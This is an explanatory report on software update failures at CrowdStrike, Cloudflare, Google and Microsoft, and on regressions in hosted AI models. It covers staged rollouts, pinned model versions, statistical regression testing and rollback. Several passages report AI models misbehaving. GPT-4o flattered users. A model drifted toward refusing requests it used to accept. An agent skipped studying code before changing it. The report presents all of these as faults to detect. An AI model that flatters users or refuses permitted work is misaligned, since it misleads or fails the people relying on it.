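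According to CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a technical guide for administrators, customers can delay updates for one to 72 hours after general release, pause them, or stay on a particular version. Customers can delay the category called system-critical content but can't pause it. A hospital could put a few computers in its IT department on early access, update office computers on general release, and delay updates to ward computers by a day.

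In July 2024, a delay of just two hours would have kept CrowdStrike's faulty file off a computer, provided that crashes elsewhere had alerted the company just as quickly. A one-hour delay would have been too short, because the computer would have received the file at 05:09 UTC, 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

Meyers sensibly recommended early access for test systems, but this can recreate the problem of the old tills, because a spare laptop in the IT department may lack the specialist programs that run on a ward. The hospital would learn more if its early group also included a few ordinary working computers that it could do without for a day.

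At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec had begun releasing updates incrementally after one crashed computers in 2007. Meyers told another member that, as far as he knew, treating detection rules with the same care as code was not standard in the industry.

### Cloudflare's Snapstone

Before releasing code, each Cloudflare team had to decide which measurements would show that the release was working, how quickly to roll it out, and what to do if it failed.

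Snapstone, which Cloudflare described in May 2026, applies the same process to configuration. It packages a change, releases it gradually, monitors its effect on the network and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it themselves, so many changes still reached the whole network at once. They can now use Snapstone for anything from a data file, like the one behind the November outage, to a single switch, like the one behind December's.

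Cloudflare has also started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One of these services is Workers, which runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers. Free customers get changes first, and the most critical groups get them more slowly. In one week Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts of Workers, some of which overlapped. The free customers are in effect a large canary group, but they can't reveal a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

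Cloudflare expects that its Snapstone system would now catch the faulty file of November 2025 after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because that file crashed the software as soon as it arrived. Snapstone offers less protection against changes that customers make themselves, such as the one that triggered Fastly's outage in 2021, because Cloudflare built it for internal changes.

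### Can security updates wait?

The main objection to staged rollouts is that attackers can strike before every customer has the update. Meyers warned the committee that a customer who delays new detection rules by 72 hours goes without them for that time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) argues that defenders have to respond as fast as modern attackers move.

Swalwell's answer was that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability", since a security product is no use on a computer that won't start. This is true, but it doesn't settle how long an update should wait. The canary calculation suggests the wait can often be short, because a fault that crashes most computers will show up in a small group within minutes. Rare or hard-to-notice faults need long stages, but they usually do less damage per hour.

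Many changes to security products are also less urgent than they seem. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used the fast route to turn off a testing tool they did not need. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

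After CrowdStrike began staging its content updates in rings, it still released 10 to 12 a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). That figure does not show how long each update takes to reach the last customer. If it takes a day, 10 to 12 updates are spreading at any moment, and engineers who see a crash have to work out which one caused it.

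The objection is much harder to answer when an attack is already spreading. A vendor then needs an emergency route that skips most of the stages, and it is difficult to stop staff from using that route for routine changes.

Holding updates back can cause other problems. After the Azure Front Door outage, Microsoft blocked configuration changes from 29 October to 5 November 2025 while it added safeguards. A year later, Microsoft lifted a temporary restriction on deployments, and an update to its network gateways resumed in several regions. Microsoft said the extra requests overloaded the service that manages the gateways. Engineers could pause the update part-way because it was moving region by region, but the trouble had begun when it restarted.

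### Fixed versions of AI models

A company that uses a hosted model through an API can often choose between a fixed version and a name that always points to the newest one. OpenAI calls fixed versions snapshots and describes them as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent.

The distinction between a dated version and the latest one goes back to at least 2023, when OpenAI let developers request either "gpt-4-0314", which was dated, or "gpt-4", which pointed to the latest. The company promised not to change a dated version in ways that would affect its output, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

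OpenAI's "chat-latest" is a current example of a moving name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it changed on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or about every six to nine weeks. On each of those dates, any program using the name got a different model without the customer changing anything. OpenAI recommends its named models for products that customers rely on.

A vendor can also change the model behind a name that doesn't include "latest". In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API and kept the name. Customers therefore have to check whether a name refers to a fixed version.

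A customer that can stay on a fixed version of a model can run its own staged rollout. For example, an insurer that uses a model to draft 10,000 letters a day could try a new version on 300 of them, chosen at random. If the new version spoils 1 per cent of letters, those 300 would very probably include at least one bad letter. But the insurer would find it only if somebody read the letters, because a badly advised customer looks the same in the system as a well-advised one.

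Customers who pin a model version can still be affected by changes to the systems around the model. The three bugs that InfoQ described in Claude's infrastructure changed the answers of models whose names and weights stayed the same. OpenAI had a similar problem on a smaller scale with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it released on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The names did not change, but OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their tests.

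The harness can also change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API, which runs the harness for customers, so that its software began condensing long conversations in the background. This could increase customers' token use. Claude Code's lower reasoning effort in March 2026 was also a change of default. A customer who wants stable behaviour therefore has to record the settings as well as the version, and specify those settings explicitly where possible.

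A pinned version also keeps its own faults, and the vendor eventually retires it. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove several older image models on 1 December, according to its *Deprecations* page. A customer who waits until the deadline must deal at once with all the changes made since its version came out, with little time to find out which matter.

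## How long does it take to notice a fault and reverse it?

Vendors usually noticed crashes within minutes or hours, but took days or weeks to recognise behavioural regressions. Times in the table are measured from the start of the fault. "By" gives the latest possible time where the vendor did not publish an exact one.

| Fault and start date | First signal | Vendor recognises a fault | First mitigation | Faulty change out of use |
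|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Within 2 min | 2 min | 25 to 40 min | 40 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 min | 4 min | 1 h 37 min | 3 h 2 min |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Not published | By 78 min | 78 min | About 99% of computers by day 11 |
| McAfee, 21 April 2010 | Probably 54 min | By 4 h 56 min | By 4 h 56 min | Not published |
| GPT-4o, 24 April 2025 | Before launch | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days |
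| Claude, corrupted text, 25 August 2025 | Not published | By 3 days | 3 days | 8 days |
| Claude, token selection, 25 August 2025 | Not published | By 10 days | 10 days | At least 18 days |
| Claude, routing error, 5 August 2025 | 24 days | By 30 days | 30 days | 44 days |
| Claude Code, word limit, 16 April 2026 | Not published | By 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Claude Code, reasoning bug, 26 March 2026 | Not published | By 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
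| Claude Code, lower effort, 4 March 2026 | "Soon after" | By 34 days | Reminders, undated | 34 days |

Cloudflare's times start from the first errors on customers' traffic, 23 minutes after the database change that caused them. CrowdStrike measured its recovery by comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the crash. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so this method could not distinguish 99 per cent from full recovery. For McAfee, Krebs on Security noted that a discussion among affected users began at 9.54 a.m. If that time is Eastern, as is the time of the next update in the same post, the discussion began 54 minutes after the release.

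Finding the cause of a fault can take much longer than noticing it. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. At Cloudflare, an automatic test detected the problem after three minutes, but the engineers suspected an attack and took 2 hours and 9 minutes to become confident that the bot-detection file was responsible. Meanwhile, they tried fixes for the wrong problem, such as limiting traffic from particular accounts.

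In the crashes, most of the time went into fixing a fault the vendor already knew about. With GPT-4o and the Claude routing error, most of it probably passed before the vendor knew about the fault. An exercise based on a crash can therefore start with the alarm, but one based on a regression has to start well before it, while participants still have reason to believe everything is normal.

A typical regression is probably shorter than the ones in these cases, because a vendor that catches one within an hour is unlikely to publish a report about it. On the other hand, a regression that nobody notices has no end date and can't appear in the table. A regression that happens in public can also be short, like Grok's in July 2025, which lasted 16 hours.

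### Why regressions take longer to notice

A language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed anything. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) put 25,282 test questions to the same model twice, using the same command. On 1.3 per cent of the questions, the model was right one time and wrong the other. When they used different software or different chips, the share rose to as much as 2.8 per cent. Answers can vary even with the random choice of words turned off, because small rounding errors depend on things like which other requests the chip is handling. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so the model's overall score hardly moved. But a user who saw only one of the answers that went wrong might reasonably have concluded that the model had got worse.

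Vendors also receive complaints all the time, and many are mistaken. When Anthropic admitted one of its faults in August 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) called the admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A vendor that investigated every complaint would waste a lot of time.

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, and users complain about one ordinary answer in 1,000 and one misrouted answer in 100. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, as at the start of the Claude routing error, complaints rise from 1,000 a day to about 1,070, an increase small enough to come from a busy Monday. At 16 per cent, the share in the worst hour, they would rise to about 2,440 a day. The real complaint rates are unknown, but the example shows how a fault could begin on 5 August but cause a noticeable jump in complaints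 only on 29 August, when a second change sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

A vendor's staff may not encounter the fault themselves. Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, not the customers' version. A separate internal experiment with how the software queued messages also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, which should help with faults that affect everyone, though programmers at an AI company may still use the product differently from a customer who leaves a session open over lunch.

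Formal evaluations catch only what they measure, as the flattery in GPT-4o and the word limit in Claude Code showed. Anthropic eventually found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, but a drop on a single evaluation can be a false alarm. A company that runs 20 independent evaluations and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each has a 64 per cent chance of at least one when nothing has changed. Anthropic had better grounds for acting because the drop appeared in two different models.

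People may also like the fault, as the users in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o seemed to, and then their reactions count in its favour.

### How many answers it takes to see a small decline

A fault that crashes every computer is obvious once the first few receive the update, but a small decline in quality takes far more evidence to detect. The amount of evidence needed can be calculated.

Suppose an AI assistant completes 70 per cent of its tasks before an update and 67 per cent afterwards. A tester compares one group of tasks done by the old version with a separate group done by the new one. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

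*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. With 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives about 3,760 tasks in each group.

| Success rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 350 |
| 65% | About 1,370 |
| 67% | About 3,760 |
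| 69% | About 33,300 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A customer that checks 50 fresh tasks a day would see scores between about 57 and 83 per cent on most days even if nothing had changed, so it could not detect a three-point drop from a single day's score.

Somebody also has to judge the answers. At two minutes each, 3,760 answers would take one person about 125 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, whereas the word limit in Claude Code lasted four days.

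Large declines take much less work to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents statistically, opens with an imagined company whose agent sends 93 per cent of customer requests to the right department on Monday. By Wednesday, the model provider has changed the underlying model and the figure has fallen to 71 per cent. The company finds out from a surge in complaints. By the formula above, checking about 45 requests from each day would have been enough to detect the drop, but the company wasn't checking.

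### Asking both versions the same questions

A tester needs far fewer answers if both versions face the same questions. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon based their method on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no worse, it should be right on about half of those, so if it is wrong on many more than half, it has probably got worse.

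Suppose a tester asks both versions 1,000 questions and they differ on 100. The old version is right on 65 of these and the new one on 35, an overall decline of three points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur about twice in 1,000 comparisons, as often as a fair coin lands heads at least 65 times in 100 tosses. If the tester had treated the same scores as two separate groups, chance would produce a decline of this size about seven times in 100, so it would have seemed unremarkable.

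If the versions differ on 10 per cent of questions, the tester needs about 870 questions to detect a fall from 70 to 67 per cent with the same significance and power as before. The advantage shrinks as answers become more random, because the versions then differ more often. If they differ on 20 per cent of questions, the tester needs about 1,750.

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on several openly available models that other engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. It flagged none of the four harmless variations on one model. Using about 20,000 questions, it detected a decline of only 0.3 per cent in a larger model. One compressed version of that larger model scored 18 per cent instead of 57. The same version did much better on other software, so most of the loss seemed to come from a bug in the software originally used to serve it.

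They also found a way to shorten the test. They asked one model each of 12,032 questions ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and got the same result every time for almost half the questions. Removing those questions nearly halved the test and kept more than 85 per cent of the answers that changed between versions. A customer could do this with its own saved questions.

The method needs questions whose answers can be marked. The main version needs answers that are either right or wrong, but Kübler and colleagues adapted it for graded scores, such as marks for the quality of a summary. It also can't detect a change in a quality that no question tests. OpenAI could have tested both versions of GPT-4o on thousands of mathematics problems without learning anything about flattery.

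### Detecting that a model has changed at all

A customer can also watch for any change in a model and investigate when one appears. Some APIs return the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates for each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities as a fingerprint for the model. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities. Because the probabilities vary between identical requests, they repeat this many times and compare the averages from two periods. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the measurements between the two periods and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large.

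They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were slight, such as one extra step of training on a single example. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method gave the altered one the higher score about 92 per cent of the time. The figure was 88 per cent for a test of 100 algebra questions and 67 per cent for a method that compares the text of longer answers. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the text comparison.

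The team then monitored 189 API endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nearly all involved models whose weights are public, which customers might have expected to stay the same. None were at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The team contacted four providers, and none confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. Even so, the team had set a high threshold for suspecting a change, so ordinary random variation is unlikely to explain most of the 37.

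The method's main limitation is that it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline, or a new chip from a new model. A customer that followed up every alarm could spend a lot of time investigating harmless maintenance. Only 23 per cent of the connection points that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, supplied the probabilities. The method would also have missed all three Claude Code faults of 2026, because the API was working normally.

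Other researchers use the text of the answers, which every provider supplies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for customers who can only send questions and read the replies. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, to compare text samples from different dates. This approach could also detect a change in the proportions of text from two models in a mixed sample. This resembles what happened when some of Claude's requests went to the wrong servers, though the experiments had not yet concentrated on chat models. The paper suggests that developers share the work through community observatories, so that each customer would not have to collect its own samples.

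### Testing the software around the model

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and use other software. They are harder to test than other AI systems because one different choice early on can change everything that follows. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how this undermines the usual assumption that the same input gives the same output. Testers can partly address this by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, an agent that books travel should not choose a more expensive flight because the customer wrote the date in a different format. But the paper finds no complete method for testing the model, its instructions, tools and memory together.

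*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that removes the randomness by saving each reply an agent receives from the model and from other tools. An engineer who changes the agent's code can then run the new code against the saved replies to see whether an old failure returns. In a trial with six recorded failures, these tests failed on faulty code and passed on sound code every time. The trial was small and used simulated models, so it is better evidence that the idea works than of how well it would work in a large product.

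This kind of recording tests the harness, not the model, because the model's replies are fixed. Anthropic could in principle have used one to check that Claude Code still passed on its earlier reasoning after an hour's break. But recorded failures protect best against faults that have happened before, and to catch this one, someone would have had to think of recording a session with a long break.

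Customers can also examine how an agent works instead of grading what it produces. InfoQ described an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it to making changes straight away. Counting such actions takes little effort and doesn't require agreement on whether each finished piece of code was good. Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms matched the causes the company reported.

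### When the monitoring fails with the service

Google recognised its June 2025 fault almost at once, but many of its customers did not. With its status page also down, Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so it failed too. According to the incident report that Ventrata reproduced, these customers had no signal that anything was wrong.

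A company that waited for Google's official confirmation before starting its fallback would have started it about 20 minutes after Google removed the cause, though many services were still down. Ventrata warned its own customers earlier, but that was still two minutes after the faulty check was off, and Ventrata believed at the time that its systems were still working.

Keeping the status page on another company's servers helps, although Cloudflare's page failed in November 2025 despite being hosted that way. During that outage, most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page depended on a service that was down. Cloudflare found that its debugging systems, which collect extra information about each unexpected error, were using so much processing power that they slowed its network's responses.

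A crashed computer may be unable to report the crash, so a vendor that relies on error reports could see fewer of them as the damage spreads. The vendor needs to count the computers still in contact and raise an alarm when the number falls. CrowdStrike used such a count to track the recovery.

Many companies have one AI model mark another's answers because human marking is slow and expensive. If both are versions of the same hosted model, one update can change both the answers and the marking. An assistant may become too agreeable just as the marking becomes too lenient, so the scores will look fine. Customers can reduce this risk by using a different vendor's model to mark the answers or by having a person mark a small sample.

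### Disagreement about what counts as worse

A sceptic could object that there is often no fact about whether an AI's behaviour is faulty. Everyone agrees that a crashed computer is broken, but an answer that seems rude to one person may seem candid to another. Lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort made it less capable but also faster, and some users may have welcomed the speed. *CASPER* (2026) cites a case study of software that detects abusive language, in which ordinary regression tests did not work well, partly because ideas of a correct answer differed.

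The objection is a strong argument against a single quality score, but a customer rarely needs such a score. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) defines harmful drift as unintended change that can violate what an application expects, such as more refusals of requests the model used to accept, or output that the next program can't read. Under this definition, an insurer and a novelist could correctly reach different judgments about the same update.

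The customer still has to write down its expectations. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases that the customer reruns whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change. The tests check for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a leak of private data, rather than for identical wording. An insurer's rules might require each letter to state the right sum, promise nothing that the policy excludes, and give the deadline for an appeal. Staff can usually agree on these rules even if they disagree about tone.

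*CASPER* divides the test cases into slices, groups of similar cases that a model should handle about equally well. The insurer might put refused claims in one slice and changes of address in another. If the new model handled refusals badly and everything else slightly better, the average could stay the same while one group of customers suffered. The insurer can also set a stricter standard for slices where mistakes do more harm. But each slice has fewer cases than the full set, so by the earlier arithmetic the insurer could detect only larger declines within it.

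Rules of this kind would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o unless somebody had thought to include one about it. An unexplained change in the model's behaviour, or a tester's remark that it feels slightly off, can point to a fault that nobody wrote a rule for.

When a vendor makes a change on purpose, the time to detection depends partly on when someone judges the change to be a fault. Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, then changed its mind about the tradeoff over the next 34 days. A customer affected by such a change can't wait for the vendor to declare a fault, because the vendor may regard the change as an improvement.

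## Why is a hosted model easier to restore than a fleet of computers?

A vendor can restore a hosted model for every customer by changing its own servers, whereas someone has to repair crashed computers one at a time, often in person. But a faulty model may give bad answers for days before the vendor restores it, and finding and correcting those answers can take a customer as long as repairing thousands of computers.

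### Why withdrawing the file did not revive crashed computers

CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file with a good one after 78 minutes, but crashed computers still had the faulty one on disk. A crashed computer had to start Windows, connect to the network and download the replacement before CrowdStrike's sensor read the old file and crashed Windows again. Some downloaded it in time. CrowdStrike advised customers to try a restart first, and to use a wired network because it would connect much faster than Wi-Fi.

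If that failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) described how to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, or in its separate recovery environment, then delete the file in CrowdStrike's folder whose name began with "C-00000291" and restart normally. These steps aren't difficult for a technician, but the software technicians use to control a computer remotely usually needs Windows to be running. CrowdStrike therefore made a video to help people working from home do the repair themselves.

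Servers rented from a cloud provider needed another method, because customers can't walk up to them. An administrator could detach the crashed server's disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file there and put the disk back. They could also restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09 UTC, but that would lose anything saved after the copy was made.

### The missing encryption keys

Many of the crashed computers used BitLocker, the Windows feature that encrypts a disk so that a thief can't read it. BitLocker may ask for a recovery key when somebody starts the computer in an unusual way, as this repair required. Each computer has its own 48-character key.

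The University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) reported that many administrators could not get at their keys. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that at some organisations the outage itself had made the keys inaccessible. This could happen if, for example, the keys were on a server that had also crashed. On 20 July CrowdStrike published what it called an experimental way to reach safe mode without a key. The security researcher Pascal Gujer tried it on a virtual machine and found it worked. The method left the disk encrypted, and the user still had to log in.

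The accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia had its keys but dreaded typing them. According to TechSpot, it had hundreds of crashed PCs and more than 100 crashed servers. Rob Woltz, one of its engineers, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard during startup. The team turned the keys into barcodes, bought scanners from office supply shops and asked remote staff to bring their computers in on Monday. Each PC took three to five minutes, and all were fixed by lunchtime, according to a Register article reposted by Cybersecurity Reads (2024). Servers took about 20 minutes each.

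### Automated repair and the road to 99 per cent

By 21 July Microsoft was offering a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, with two options. One deleted the file directly but might need the BitLocker key. The other started the computer in safe mode, often without the key, but needed the password of an account with administrator rights. Microsoft also provided a way for computers that could not use USB sticks to start from a repair server on the same part of the office network.

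CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July. When a computer contacted CrowdStrike's servers, they sent its sensor a command to quarantine the faulty file, as it would a virus. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, explains that this could take two or three restarts. The sensor still had to remove the file before loading it, so a computer that crashed too early to get online had to be repaired in person.

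The number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was back to more than 97 per cent of its pre-crash level by the evening of 24 July and about 99 per cent by the evening of 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered was lower. If 20 per cent of all sensors went offline on 19 July, a return to 97 per cent would mean that customers had recovered 85 per cent of the crashed machines. If 60 per cent went offline, they would have recovered 95 per cent. CrowdStrike has not said what share of its sensors went offline.

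Important servers often came back sooner than other machines. Tully and colleagues measured a median interruption of 5.1 hours at the hospital groups whose record-system connections failed. IT staff probably restored the servers that everyone depended on before the computers at individual desks.

### Why Delta took longer

Delta Air Lines cancelled 32 per cent of its flights on the Friday of the crash and 36 per cent on the Sunday, according to CIO Dive. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled 1,160 flights on Monday, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Delta did not return to normal until Thursday. In a regulatory filing published by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the airline counted about 7,000 cancellations over five days and estimated the direct effect on its revenue at $380 million.

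The amount of repair work is part of the explanation. Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that 60 per cent of its most important applications, including their backups, ran on Windows (Travel Weekly, *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*). Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, cancelled relatively few flights, KQED reported.

But repairs alone may not account for five days. At Grant Thornton's 20 minutes per server, 40,000 servers would take about 13,300 staff hours. If 500 people were working at all times, they would finish in a little over a day. Delta has not published the size of its repair team, so this is only a rough check.

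Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, blamed most of the delay on a crew-tracking tool that could not process the huge number of changes that had built up, so the airline did not know where its crews were. Every cancelled flight also left people and aircraft in the wrong city, which meant more changes. According to AviationPros' *Why Delta Was Hit So Hard by the Global IT Outage*, some companies can reopen after a few hours and work through the backlog, but an airline has to coordinate its crews, aircraft and connecting passengers again.

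CrowdStrike, which Delta has sued, instead blamed the airline's "antiquated IT infrastructure", according to KSL's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over software update that prompted mass flight disruptions*, and Microsoft also disputed Delta's account. All three companies had money or reputation at stake, but their explanations are compatible, since an old crew-tracking system might well handle a backlog badly. People running an exercise could usefully ask which of their organisation's systems would have the most work waiting when it restarted.

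### The hours of work

Repairing endpoints takes more labour as the number of machines grows. If each of the 8.5 million devices that Microsoft estimated were affected had taken 15 minutes to repair, the total would have been about 2.1 million staff hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,200 people. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and Grant Thornton's repair times show how much the total depends on it.

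| Time per machine | Basis | Total for 8.5 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Grant Thornton's PCs, with barcode scanners | About 570,000 hours |
| 15 minutes | Assumed average | About 2.1 million hours |
| 20 minutes | Grant Thornton's servers | About 2.8 million hours |

The true total could be lower, because some machines recovered after a restart. But the table leaves out travel, the search for keys and the time employees spent waiting.

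About 8,700 computers crashed at ECU Health. Repairing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,175 hours of work, or more than five eight-hour days for a team of 50 technicians.

The provider of a hosted model can roll it back in one operation, however many people use it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT's users in about a day, and they did not have to repair anything themselves. With a tenth as many users, OpenAI would have had fewer servers to change, but the work would have been much the same.

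A company waiting for a hosted model to be restored can only switch to another model or do the work by hand. It cannot speed up the restoration the way Grant Thornton could, by buying scanners and deciding which computers to fix first.

Microsoft has since tried to make restoring computers more like restoring hosted services. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes a Windows 11 feature for computers that repeatedly fail to start. The computer opens its recovery environment, connects to the network and looks for a fix from Microsoft. The faulty software is not running during the download, so the computer does not have to get the fix before it crashes, as computers did in July 2024.

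The feature is off by default on computers that an organisation manages, so the customers most likely to need it have to turn it on beforehand. It works only over wired networks or Wi-Fi with an ordinary password, and only if Microsoft has a fix. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, expects that staff will still have to handle PCs one by one because of BitLocker keys.

A more drastic option, Cloud Rebuild, reinstalls Windows and its drivers over the internet even when the computer will not start (Bowden, July 2026, *Microsoft announces new Cloud Rebuild recovery feature for Windows 11*). It was in a preview update by November (Harper, 2026, *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers*).

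### What slows a hosted recovery

A hosted service can struggle to restart even after its vendor has removed the fault. In June 2025 Google turned off the faulty quota check everywhere within 40 minutes, and its smaller regions recovered first. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, one of the largest regions. According to Google's report, which Ventrata reproduced, so many copies of the crashed program restarted there at once that their requests overloaded the database they all needed.

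Suppose 10,000 programs restart together and the database can answer 500 requests a second. If the requests queued, the database would answer them all in 20 seconds. But if every program times out after a second and retries, the database receives thousands of new requests each second and wastes capacity on old ones that the programs have abandoned. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits for a random time after each failure and the maximum wait doubles with each attempt. Once the maximum reaches 32 seconds, the 10,000 requests arrive at about 310 a second, which the database can handle.

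Google's program lacked this feature, so engineers had to limit how quickly copies restarted and send some requests to other databases. A hosted AI model could have the same problem if thousands of customers' programs kept resending failed requests, so customers should check how their software handles retries.

Vendors can also lock themselves out of their own tools. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, which run on its network. During the outages of November and December 2025, Cloudflare found that these products kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed to fix the problem. Engineers call this a circular dependency, because staff need the tools to repair the network but can't reach them unless the network is working.

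Cloudflare had emergency access, but only a few people could use it, and it worked for a limited set of tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access to 18 key services. It had also held a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff to give engineers practice using the emergency routes.

Customers had a similar problem in November, when the login page for Cloudflare's control panel failed. Those who were already logged in, or who had an access token for Cloudflare's API, could still change their settings. Customers can create such a token in advance, but only if they foresee needing one. Companies that use an AI model to diagnose faults or write messages to customers should likewise check what their staff would do if the model itself failed.

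### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only the answers a model gives afterward. Anyone who invested in a bad business on GPT-4o's advice in April 2025 did not get the money back when OpenAI restored the old model. Code that Claude Code wrote in March 2026 stayed in customers' programs after Anthropic fixed the product. A programmer can remove faulty code, but by then colleagues may have written other code that depends on it.

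A crash causes less of this damage because it stops the work. A faulty model that keeps answering produces more answers to check every day, so the amount of damage depends heavily on how long the fault lasts.

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to decide 2,000 claims a day, and a fault in the model lasts 15 days, as Claude Code's reasoning bug did. Reviewing the 30,000 decisions at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for ten people. In that time, the same ten people could repair 10,000 crashed computers at 15 minutes each. If the vendor had reversed the fault after one day, the review would have taken about 167 hours.

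The insurer could save time by running the 30,000 claims through the restored model and reviewing only those where the decision changes. If 4 per cent changed, staff would have 1,200 claims to check, which would take 100 hours. Some decisions would change by chance, since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. This shortcut works only if the insurer has kept the original claims and the exact instructions it gave the model.

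Records also help narrow the search. In the early weeks of the Claude routing error, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. At that rate, about 240 of the 30,000 decisions would have come from those servers. Without the vendor's logs, the insurer could not tell which ones, and would have to review all 30,000 or accept some risk.

Even a perfect review may come too late for some people. A customer whose claim the model wrongly refused may already have borrowed money or missed the deadline to appeal. It makes sense to start with the decisions that do the most harm or are hardest to undo, rather than the oldest.

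A restored model can also receive the faulty model's bad answers as input. ChatGPT's memory may have given the old GPT-4o some of the flattering exchanges that the same user had with its replacement. OpenAI has not reported whether this affected the restored model's answers. A company faces a similar risk if its assistant searches internal documents and staff saved the faulty model's summaries among them.

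### AI systems that nobody can restore centrally

Some AI models, such as those in CrowdStrike's sensor, run on customers' devices, and every device has to install the replacement for a faulty model. If a model on a phone or a till gives poor answers but the device still works, it can download a correction the next time it connects. Some devices will stay offline for weeks and keep the faulty model. If the update stops a device from starting, the owner has to repair it using safe mode or a USB stick. After McAfee's faulty update in 2010, technicians had to visit machines that had lost their network connections.

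Other customers download a model's weights and run them on their own servers. The publisher can issue a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. It may not know who has them, particularly if customers have adapted the model or passed it on. The advantage for these customers is that nobody else can change their model without their knowledge, and if they keep the previous weights, they can go back to them without asking the publisher.

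Rollback also requires that the previous version still exist. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had replaced that version only days before. Suppose instead that a customer moves to a new model in March, the vendor retires the old one in June, and the customer discovers in August that the new one has been misreading a certain kind of contract. The customer has to correct the fault by changing the model's instructions, wait for the vendor's next version, or move to another supplier. None of these options restores the behaviour the customer had tested.

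The stored copy can also be bad, as it was in the Azure Front Door outage, when the faulty settings overwrote it. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it kept only the latest version that had passed its tests, and a fault in that version appeared later. A customer that has rewritten its prompts for a new model may also find that the old model works less well with them than it did with the original prompts.

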